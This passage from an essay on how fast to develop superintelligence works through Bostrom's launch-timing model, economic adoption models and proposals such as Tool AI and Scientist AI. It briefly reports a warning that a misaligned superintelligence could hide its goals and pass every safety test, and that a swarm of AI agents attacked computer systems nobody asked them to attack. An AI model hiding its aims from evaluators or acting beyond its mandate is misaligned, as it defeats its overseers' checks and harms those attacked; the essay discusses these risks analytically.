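more years. The first part is the time they live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years it would bring.

To find the best date, differentiate E(t) and set the result to zero. Writing p for the launch risk at that date, and dividing by the chance of still being alive, gives

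1 − m₀(1 − p) ÷ m₁ + rp ÷ m₁ = 0.

These terms describe what happens if people wait slightly longer. They gain some ordinary life, they may die before a launch that would have worked, and the launch becomes safer. Solving for p gives the risk at which they should stop waiting:

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

With Bostrom's numbers, this is 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or 18.6 percent. The wait is ln(p₀ ÷ p) ÷ r years, or about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. Both match his published table, but another entry in the table is wrong. For a risk that starts at 95 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

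If safety research achieves nothing, r is zero and the formula gives 97 percent again. Very fast progress also leads to a short wait, because the risk soon becomes small. With a starting risk of 50 percent, people should launch at once if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, after 9.4 years if it falls by 10 percent, and after 1.7 years if it falls by 90 percent.

The exact date matters less than these results suggest. The next table starts from a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year.

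| Wait | Risk at launch | People now alive who die waiting | Average years of life left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | None | 1,120 |
| 8 months | 19% | 2% | 1,121 |
| 5 years | 12% | 12% | 1,094 |
| 10 years | 7% | 22% | 1,023 |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 52% | 692 |

Life expectancy is highest with a wait of eight months, but that wait adds less than one year to an average of 1,120 years. Waiting five years instead lowers the average by only about 2 percent and cuts the risk of extinction from 19 to 12 percent. So even people who care mostly about themselves could wait several years for the sake of others without losing much.

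The model also overstates how many people die during a short wait, because Bostrom gives everyone the same risk of death every year, while most real deaths come late in life. At his assumed risk of 2.5 percent a year, 205 million people would die in the first year, but about 63 million people (0.77 percent of the population) actually die each year. Putting the actual rate into his formula lowers the acceptable launch risk from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is then about 11 years instead of eight months.

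That is an average over everyone alive. For a very old person with a 10 percent chance of dying each year, launching is worthwhile under the formula even at a risk of almost 50 percent.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds other things people might care about in their own lives. Each row of this table includes the changes from the rows above it, and the launch risk again falls by 10 percent a year.

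| Version of the model | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| Some aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the benefit of a successful launch is centuries away, while the danger of dying in the launch is near. Adding the discount rate to the formula's denominator lowers the acceptable risk to 15 percent.

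The better life would be after the launch, the sooner people want to launch, but only up to a point. Even if life became infinitely good, people in this version of the model should wait whenever the launch risk was above 34 percent, because a safer launch would give them a better chance of reaching that life. If the improvement is large enough, discounting shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better years to start soon.

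The last row accounts for most people's unwillingness to risk their remaining years on a coin flip to double them. Bostrom uses a typical figure from health economics, under which doubling a person's remaining life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept a 60 percent chance of doubling their remaining years against a 40 percent chance of immediate death. Many people would surely refuse that too, so these preferences are only mildly cautious.

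Using the actual death rate makes less difference once discounting and a better life are included. In the third version, it lengthens the wait from zero to a little over two years when starting at 20 percent, and from 6.7 to 11 years when starting at 50 percent.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far the model has assumed that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to improve in a burst once developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, but haven't yet released it widely. Researchers could then study the real system under controlled conditions, instead of only weaker ones, and use its abilities to speed up their work.

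In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five more years, and 2 percent a year after that. A system with a 20 percent risk on the day developers finish it would have a 14 percent risk after less than four months and a 10 percent risk after 1.3 years. Another five years would lower it only to 8 percent. The best pause therefore lasts 1.3 years, until the rapid fall in risk ends.

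The same assumption gives people a reason to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI would normally take five years to build, the risk starts at 20 percent, and safety research before then reduces it by 5 percent a year. If nobody can speed up development, the best plan is to launch about nine months after AGI arrives, at a risk of 9.4 percent. If developers could have AGI immediately, the best plan would be to pause for 1.3 years and then launch at a risk of 10.5 percent. People would get the benefits about four and a half years earlier, and the risk would be about one percentage point higher. Bostrom calls this strategy of building AGI quickly and then pausing before launch "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

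But the burst is his assumption, and nobody has measured one. The calculation also assumes that rushing to build AGI doesn't make it more dangerous. If developers who skipped those five years of preparation faced a 25 percent risk when AGI arrived, instead of 20 percent, the risk after the same pause would be 13 percent, and hurrying would look much less attractive. The case for pausing after AGI arrives is stronger than the case for hurrying towards it, because the pause is worthwhile under many of his assumptions even if nobody speeds up the earlier work.

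Bostrom also considers what happens if people don't know how dangerous the finished system is. He starts with seven possible levels of risk from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, developers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In the scenario above, the first test comes after about two months, when the average estimate is 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent.

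Developers should then use test results to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date. In that scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduces the average launch risk from 23 to 21 percent. If safety improves faster in the later years, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, although the risk rises slightly. The tests are reliable only if a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well until it is over. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, might hide both its goals and its intelligence, which could let it pass every test.

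The best length for a pause also depends on people's risk of dying from other causes. Bostrom thinks AI just short of AGI is more likely to raise death rates at first than to lower them, since it could help people make weapons quickly while new medicines still need trials. If death rates doubled, the best pause in his main scenario would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months for a system that starts at 20 percent risk. But a treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would make waiting much easier. He says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching.

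### Leaving out future people

Bostrom's formula closely resembles Binder's, in which people should launch when the risk falls to h ÷ (r + h). Since m₁ is tiny, the main difference is that Bostrom uses a person's yearly risk of dying, 2.5 percent, in place of humanity's yearly risk of extinction, which might be 0.1 percent. This raises the acceptable launch risk from 0.9 to 18.6 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the wait shortens from 29 years to eight months. For someone who counts only present people, a death from cancer during the wait is as bad as a death in a failed launch, but for someone who also counts future people, the failed launch is much worse because nobody would live afterwards.

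People can give weight both to those now alive and to humanity's future. Suppose the background extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk starts at 20 percent. If the whole of humanity's future counts as much as the people now alive, the acceptable launch risk is about 10 percent and the best wait is six and a half years. If the future counts nine times as much, the acceptable risk is about 2 percent and the best wait is 20 years.

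On LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom posted the paper, one reader tested something similar by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9, which would cut the risk at launch from 19 to 6 percent.

Häggström objects most strongly to the paper's omission of future generations. Bostrom's earlier work had helped persuade many people that the distant future matters, and Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first. Häggström calls the paper's statement that it covers only existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies.

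Another participant in the LessWrong discussion asked what the model would have implied for earlier generations. If people in 1500 had been offered 1,400 years of life at a 90 percent risk of extinction, then under the simplest version they should have accepted rather than give up the chance forever. Had they accepted, probably nobody born since would have existed. This is a strong objection to using the model alone, though it doesn't show that present people's deaths should count for little.

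Bostrom answered that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct overall. He thinks it may deserve a place in what he calls a "moral parliament", where someone unsure which moral view is right gives each plausible view some influence. His earlier papers had likewise examined the impersonal view on its own. He had planned to cover that view in this paper too, but left it out because the paper was already long.

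That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but a parliament still has to reach a decision. Under the assumptions in the first table, if it agreed to wait five years, present people would lose about 2 percent of their expected life, and the risk of extinction would fall by nearly seven percentage points. A fair bargain between the representatives of present and future people would probably mean waiting several years, much longer than eight months.

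Some readers thought Bostrom had given present people too little priority. One argued that if 10²³ possible future people each count as much as someone alive, the billions who exist now count for almost nothing. This reader thought policy should usually favour people who are alive or soon will be, and that most people's behaviour supports this, since families are having fewer children and politicians mostly argue about the living. But the reader admitted that the case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low.

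Bostrom made a related point about governments, which spend far more on current citizens than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out. The critic said almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if everyone alive could still live happily. People who would react that way very likely give the future some weight, and by the calculation above, a moderate weight is enough to lengthen the wait from months to years.

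### Does the answer depend on 1,400 years?

Another reader complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that with a million years, an immediate launch would have been best under the model in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. He had wanted only to show that life expectancy could rise despite a high risk, and he pointed out that launching at once isn't always best under his later models, even if people would live for a billion years.

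His defence could have been stronger, because the exact lifespan hardly matters even in the simpler timing model, provided it is long.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Acceptable risk | Best wait from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 6% | 10.8 years |
| 200 years | 15% | 2.5 years |
| 1,400 years | 19% | 8 months |
| 1 million years | 19% | 5 months |

If a successful launch would give people a million years of life and the risk of failure starts at 50 percent, they should still wait about nine years. A longer life after the launch means they lose more by dying during the wait, but they also lose more if the launch fails.

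Much more depends on whether superintelligence stops ageing at all, as the first row shows. The best wait also depends on whether people could get similar benefits another way. Several readers mentioned longevity research and brain preservation, in which people's brains are preserved after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If that worked, dying during the wait would not be final. Bostrom replied that current preservation methods may well be good enough, but hardly anyone uses them. He thinks longevity medicine would be easier to spread, though progress has been slow. Weaker AI might speed it up, which he considers another reason to start any pause as late as possible. He doesn't estimate how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is, although one could lengthen the best wait by decades.

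In the model, a failed launch is the end of life, but it might also be worse than death. One reader feared that powerful people could align AI to themselves and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failure were as bad as success is good, the acceptable risk would fall by half, from 18.6 to 9.3 percent. On the other hand, Bostrom mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. People could then tolerate a higher chance of misalignment, as long as the survivors had lives worth living.

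### What people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected on LessWrong that ordinary people have goals the model leaves out. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. On children, Bostrom repeated that people also care about their elderly parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He agreed that the wish for the world to continue needed a separate analysis. He also said that most people already can't explain how their devices work, and that AI could help by explaining things or improving people's minds.

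His last answer doesn't fully address the gradualist concern. People can use a phone without understanding its circuits because they know from experience how it affects their lives, but they have no experience of living for 1,400 years among machines far more intelligent than they are. A superintelligence could explain that world to them only after the launch, when it would be too late to decide against it.

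Häggström doubts that most people share the preferences in the model. He thinks that if they were asked what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would reject the question rather than say 95, 20 or even 1 percent. He calls it paternalism to impose such a gamble on people on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A survey of people who have had the choice carefully explained to them would be useful, but neither Häggström nor Bostrom offers one.

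### How people quote the paper

Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison and "swift to harbor" as general support for speeding up AI, without the assumptions behind them. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for keeping to a message. He had stated that the analysis doesn't support any specific policy. But in his conclusion he calls surgery, without qualification, the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, which is true at most for people who care only about those now alive.

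In the copy of the paper on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong version he writes only that this "becomes plausible". The second wording is much easier to defend, because whether people can expect to live longer depends on how risky a launch would be and how fast safety improves, and nobody knows either.

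Early quotations were more careful than Kulveit feared. In February 2026 the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted Bostrom's abstract, including the words "from a person-affecting stance". A later LessWrong post, *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, repeats the 97 percent figure but gives its assumptions and describes it as the simplest case.

Häggström worried most about policymakers, and especially about Amodei, whose desire to build powerful AI might make him too ready to accept Bostrom's reasoning. Whether or not Amodei read the paper, he called for slower development that September.

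## When do economic models favour slow adoption?

Bostrom's model treats superintelligence as a single launch that reaches everyone on the same day. Economists more often ask how quickly businesses should adopt a technology that makes them more productive but may do harm. Their answers range from immediate adoption to a wait of almost sixty years, depending on the kind of harm they consider and how people would find out about it.

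### Harm that people may be unable to undo

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. In their example, secondary schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after discovering that they harm learning.

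People grow more confident with each year that passes without a disaster. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance at the start that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years the chance that one is still coming is about 8 percent, and after 40 years about 3 percent. A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain in a year exceeds

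chance of disaster that year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck.

Waiting therefore has option value, and the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. A disaster would cost a sector between one and five times its output, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch away from it. They report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

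| Stage | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

The faster-improving technology gets an earlier start but spreads much more slowly. One reason is that damage grows with the technology's power, so a sector stuck with a fast-improving technology loses more every year. The other is that delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far ahead. With growth of 3.8 percent and a discount rate of 4 percent, the technology's output a century from now is worth about four-fifths as much as today's, so losing a few early years takes away only a small part of the total.

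This result reverses if the damage in a sector would be smaller than what the technology produces there. Faster growth is then a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually. Damage at least as large as a sector's whole output is plausible for software that runs a power grid, but much less so for software that drafts letters.

Unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use according to the danger in each sector. If that is too complicated, governments could keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let firms in other sectors decide when to adopt it.

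### Harm that people discover only through use

In that model, people learn about the danger by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replies that people may learn about many of AI's harms only by using it, in which case they would learn little by waiting.

A 2024 draft of the paper sets this out in a model with two periods. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a one in three chance that it also does damage of 4. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without any learning, nobody should adopt it, because the average result is a loss of 0.33 per period. But if full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, people can stop in time for the second. Adopting it at once is then worth

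−0.33 + 0.9 × 0.67 × 1 = 0.27.

People should accept an expected loss at first because of what they will learn from it.

If they can't stop, the same plan has an expected loss of 0.63, and they should leave the technology alone. If the chance of harm is slightly lower, at 27 percent, adoption without learning would still lose on average, but the best plan is to start at about 45 percent of full scale and expand if no harm appears. So a limited trial can be better than waiting even when adoption is irreversible.

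Gans accepts that laboratory tests work for many physical products and medical treatments, but they work less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and have much wider effects once everyone uses it. A short test could also make a technology look worse than it is. Chatbots might at first demoralise students by making their assessments less meaningful, but later give them personal tuition.

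This is a good objection to long waits for ordinary products, but it depends on harm appearing soon enough for people to act on it. Five years of full asbestos use would have revealed very little about its harm. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, but nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use in a few sectors might speed up learning, but leave that possibility to later research.

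### Time for displaced workers to move

Gradual adoption can make sense even if everyone knows that a technology is safe. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) study workers whose jobs disappear while the economy as a whole gets richer. Their main example is Americans who had routine clerical, sales, factory or transport jobs in 1985. By 2007 these workers' pay had fallen 16 percent behind that of similar people in other jobs.

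In the model, only 2.7 percent of displaced workers move to unaffected jobs each year, a rate chosen to match this record. At that rate, about three-quarters would still be in the declining jobs after ten years, competing with machines that keep getting cheaper. A temporary tax on the machines supports these workers' wages while they look for other work. Lehr and Restrepo find that the best tax starts at 7 to 16 percent, depending on how well workers can borrow and share risks, and shrinks as workers leave. In their most cautious version, the tax falls from 7 percent to 2.5 percent by 2010.

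They measure the cost in welfare rather than output. Without a tax, automation raises the welfare of unaffected workers by 8 percent and lowers that of displaced workers by 1 to 3 percent. The tax raises displaced workers' welfare by 2 to 4 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by 1 to 2 points. With the tax, unaffected workers still gain a lot from automation and displaced workers no longer lose.

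The tax does little damage because it prevents only the least useful automation. If machines cost 10 percent more, firms still use them for any task where they are much cheaper than a worker. Slower technical progress makes all the machines more expensive to produce and raises no revenue to share out. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if automation technology had advanced at half the speed, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower, even with no tax. Their work therefore supports slowing the use of a technology but not its development. A pause on training new AI models would be more like slower progress than like the tax.

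Governments wouldn't need the tax if they could find displaced workers and pay them directly, but this is hard. For each dollar that American workers lost to foreign competition, the federal programme meant to help them paid out less than one extra cent. By keeping wages higher in declining jobs, the tax also gives people less reason to leave them. If workers respond strongly to this, the government should phase the tax out sooner.

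The best pace depends mostly on how fast workers can move to other industries. Colombia cut its tariffs sharply between 1990 and 1992. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that it should still have had a quarter of its original protection ten years after the reform began. Colombia's speed would have been right if 20 percent of workers in the affected industries could have moved each year, but the estimate, based on wages, is only 3 percent. Polanyi similarly compared the pace of enclosure with the pace of new employment.

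AI may not fit the model so well. Displaced clerks could eventually find work elsewhere because most other jobs were unaffected. If AI took over most jobs within a few years, extra time to find new work would help much less, and people would need another source of income.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones asks how long people should use an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal the next year, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction a year. People should keep using it as long as

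value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the left side is roughly 6. The right side is larger, at 10, so using the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for additional money. The left side rises, and they should stop using the AI when it reaches 10.

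How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
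| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth adds little to the value of life. On the model's scale, a year of life is worth 6 units to an average American today and would be worth 7 with infinite consumption. Someone with these preferences would therefore accept at most a one in seven chance of death to become infinitely rich.

The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side falls to 5, and the average American should never start using the AI, for all three values of γ. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", so his model can't be used to decide how much risk to take. But it does show that two people who agree about AI's benefits can reach opposite conclusions if their estimates of the yearly risk differ by one percentage point.

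Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. If γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times what they consume in a year, so they should start using the AI even at a risk of 2 percent a year. This supports the complaint that a slowdown chosen by rich countries might not suit poor ones.

Longer life raises the extinction risk people would accept much more than wealth does, because an additional healthy year doesn't lose its value the way an additional dollar does. Jones finds that if AI also lowers death rates, people with a γ of 2 or more may accept large extinction risks. Suppose AI would double the 40 years an average person has left, without making those years any better. The gamble would raise life expectancy at any risk below 50 percent. If people discount future years at 3 percent, the limit is about 23 percent, which is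 still higher than the one in seven they would accept for infinite wealth. High risks are acceptable in Bostrom's model for the same reason.

### Safety research before development

People in Jones's simple model can decide only how long to use a dangerous AI. In Gan's model, a lab can also take time to make the AI safer, and a year of safety research before development cuts the risk of losing control from 75 to 8 percent. Development itself, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, still takes 18 months.

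The plan works so well partly because the lab's computing power quadruples during the year of safety research. Development that would have taken half of the lab's computing power then takes only an eighth, and safety research gets the rest. By the end, this research makes the final model more than a hundred times less dangerous than it would have been with no safety research.

Customers get no service for the whole 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the value over five years, because the later services come from better models and far more computing power. A milder plan that starts with seven and a half months of safety research and then gives customers some service would lower five-year value by only 4.1 percent.

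Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so Gan estimated it from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that supplied the 75 percent figure. The group thought the risk would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors had to approve each company's safety case. Gan treats that requirement as a year's pause, which implies that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger.

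If safety research is as productive as Gan estimates, the stricter plan leaves a risk of 2 percent and the milder plan leaves 8 percent. The stricter plan would also leave 8 percent if the research were only 69 percent as productive as he estimates. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that stretched development from 18 months to 30 would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Both plans also depend on early lessons still applying to later models. If half of that knowledge became useless, even the stricter plan would stay within Gan's monthly risk limit only if safety research were more productive than he estimates.

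The starting risk is also disputed. Gan cites another group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the danger from AI at 5 to 10 percent. If the starting risk is lower, the same year of delay would prevent much less harm.

The model has only one lab, which does as the regulator asks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition. Three labs racing for commercial leadership take 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule designed to serve their joint interests. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow down only partway, and much of the danger remains.

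### What the models count

| Model | What going slowly loses | What the model leaves out | Unknown that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Output | Lives saved by earlier cures | Size of the harm and whether people can undo it |
| Gans | Benefits of early use, including what people learn | Harms that take decades to appear | Whether people can detect harm without wide use |
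| Lehr and Restrepo | Cheaper goods and higher wages for unaffected workers | Catastrophes and better medicine | How fast displaced workers can move |
| Jones | Consumption and, in the fuller version, years of life | Displaced workers and what safety research could achieve | Yearly extinction risk and the value of γ |
| Gan | AI services for customers | Lives saved by earlier cures, and displaced workers | How productive safety research is |

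Only Jones counts the lives that faster progress might save, and including them greatly increases the risk worth taking in his model. The other models may therefore imply too slow a pace of adoption.

In Gan's case, counting these lives probably wouldn't change the conclusion. If delaying AI's cures by a year led to 23 million deaths, as in the earlier example, 0.3 percent of the people alive would die. If losing control of AI would kill everyone, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost as long as it lowered the risk of losing control by more than 0.3 percentage points. Gan's plan lowers that risk by 67 points, so it would still save more lives than it lost even if he has overestimated the reduction a hundredfold.

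But the same deaths could matter a great deal for Acemoglu and Lensman. If medicine were among the last sectors to adopt AI, 43 years late, and those cures were delayed just as long, about a billion people would die who could have lived. Their timetable would be reasonable for medicine only if using AI there early risked a similar number of deaths.

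## Can urgent benefits come early while other changes go slowly?

The billion deaths in the last example come from making medicine wait while other sectors adopt AI first. Gradualists usually answer that medicine doesn't have to wait. Their reasons for going slowly concern changes in people's minds, values and institutions, and apply much less to a vaccine or a better crop.

Parents already know from life as it is now that they want a child without malaria. If a malaria vaccine proves harmful, doctors can stop giving it. The vaccine also doesn't change what people value, so if they still approve of it years later, their approval is good evidence that it was worth having. A drug that made people permanently content with their government would have none of these three advantages.

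Some medicines are harder to classify because they also change society. American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960 after checking it much as they would any other drug. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that it helped women marry later and train as doctors and lawyers. Few people now wish regulators had held the pill back until society was ready, but its effect on a patient was much easier to judge than its effect on marriage. A treatment for ageing would raise the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

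### Speeding up some technologies and slowing others

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom called the general strategy differential development, which means speeding up protective or plainly beneficial technologies while slowing dangerous ones. He doubted that people could permanently block a technology with large commercial potential, but thought they might influence which technologies came first. People would be much safer if a broad antiviral drug arrived ten years before the tools to engineer a deadly virus than if the order were reversed.

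Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022. They recommended speeding up technologies that make a risky technology safer, defend people against it, or replace it. A containment building makes a nuclear reactor safer, a vaccine defends people against an engineered virus, and solar panels can replace coal.

This strategy requires people to separate good technology from bad, which can be hard. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb is done by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor. Since the same machines serve both purposes, governments send inspectors to check how people use them.

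People also have to foresee what each technology will do. Around 1930, manufacturers began replacing poisonous and flammable refrigerants with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed ideal and safe. In 1974, chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Anyone following Sandbrink's advice in the 1930s would probably have sped up the switch.

### AI for science without autonomous agents

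In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre tries to separate useful AI from dangerous AI by what each system can do. He would stop companies from building systems that are highly autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. He would allow systems with only one of these properties and require careful management of those with two. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go better than any human but can do nothing else.

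Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and thinks they could provide nearly everything people want from AI. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that the way to speed up medicine is to give biologists and chemists better tools. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way and calls that "a real cost".

Aguirre thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can build the more powerful systems later, once they know how to do so safely, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That is true if the wait is short. At today's death rate, about 4 percent of the people now alive would die within five years, but at least 14 percent would die within twenty, mostly people who are already old. The longer wait seems more likely, because Aguirre wants mathematical guarantees that AI systems will stay under control, which he calls a very ambitious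 programme.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) would allow highly capable general systems but remove their agency, meaning their pursuit of goals through action. One part of their proposed "Scientist AI" produces theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

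They argue that such a system could design experiments without wanting anything. Suppose two theories of why a cancer drug stops working are equally likely. If both predict that a blood test will be positive half the time, the test can't help choose between them. If one theory predicts a positive biopsy 90 percent of the time and the other predicts one 10 percent of the time, a biopsy would be very informative. The system can work this out from its predictions alone, and a human scientist decides whether to carry out the biopsy.

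However, other people could turn a non-agentic system into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve some goal, then carries out the answer. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by agents, but a company in a hurry could leave it out. Their paper also sets out a research plan, so it can't show that the system would match an agent at science.

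Specialised systems can be dangerous too. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had altered drug-design software to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidate poisons, including the nerve agent VX. Holding back autonomous AI would reduce the danger of losing control of it, but would do little to stop someone from misusing a tool like this.

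### Do the largest medical gains need general AI?

Demsas (2026) points out in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* that people who promise AI will cure cancer have different kinds of AI in mind. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has described a man who used ChatGPT to find the people and methods he needed to make a personalised vaccine for his dog. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI systems to build better AI systems until one is capable enough to cure cancer. A ban on autonomous general AI would still allow AlphaFold but would rule out Amodei's approach.

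Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, told the Center for Humane Technology that medicine's recent progress with AI has come from the first kind of system, a model that scientists build for one problem using carefully selected data. Such models can find breast cancer in mammograms, predict whether a new compound will be toxic, and help surgeons judge whether they have removed a whole tumour.

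Earlier detection alone could save many people. According to Demsas, nearly everyone whose breast cancer is caught before it spreads survives at least five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread to other organs. She also cites a trial in which AI-assisted screening led to 12 percent fewer cancers appearing between scheduled mammograms.

Javorsky doubts that a lack of general intelligence is holding back cancer research. She says there are already more scientists than laboratories can support, and that biology has no basic laws from which an AI could calculate what a tumour will do. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* also lists poor data and badly designed incentives as obstacles. She also contrasts more than $540 billion of spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026 with the $7.2 billion budget of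 the US National Cancer Institute.

The spending comparison is weaker than it looks, because investors who didn't build data centres wouldn't necessarily fund cancer research. Her stronger point is that more ideas won't help much if nobody can test them. Mahajan's *AI After Drug Development* makes the same point about drug candidates.

But a much more capable AI might need fewer tests. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, an imagined believer in superintelligence replies that such an AI would design better experiments and find patterns in forgotten data. The article mocks the believer's confidence but accepts that a little extra intelligence could solve many problems in biology. In *F Cancer*, the AI critic Gary Marcus agrees with much of what Javorsky says but thinks beating cancer will also require AI that can reason more deeply about chemistry, physics and biology.

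Javorsky and Aguirre both work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so their agreement isn't independent support. Still, they are probably right about the next few years, when patients have most to gain from better screening and from drugs that specialised tools can help design. Their case is much weaker for someone who hopes to avoid ageing altogether. Nobody knows of a specialised tool that would make that possible, and nearly all the people who think it will happen soon expect general AI to achieve it.

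### The 2026 dispute over pacing AI

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the US government to develop ways of slowing AI in case this became necessary. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a signer, as saying that most signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown that would still leave AI progressing much faster than it is now. In Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, the Institute for Progress proposed preparing for a slowdown with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

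Amodei went further in his September essay. He wanted to slow AI because it had begun to speed up its own development, even though he had lost his father and had himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years before. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He wrote that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Bostrom similarly argues for pausing late, when there is something worth studying.

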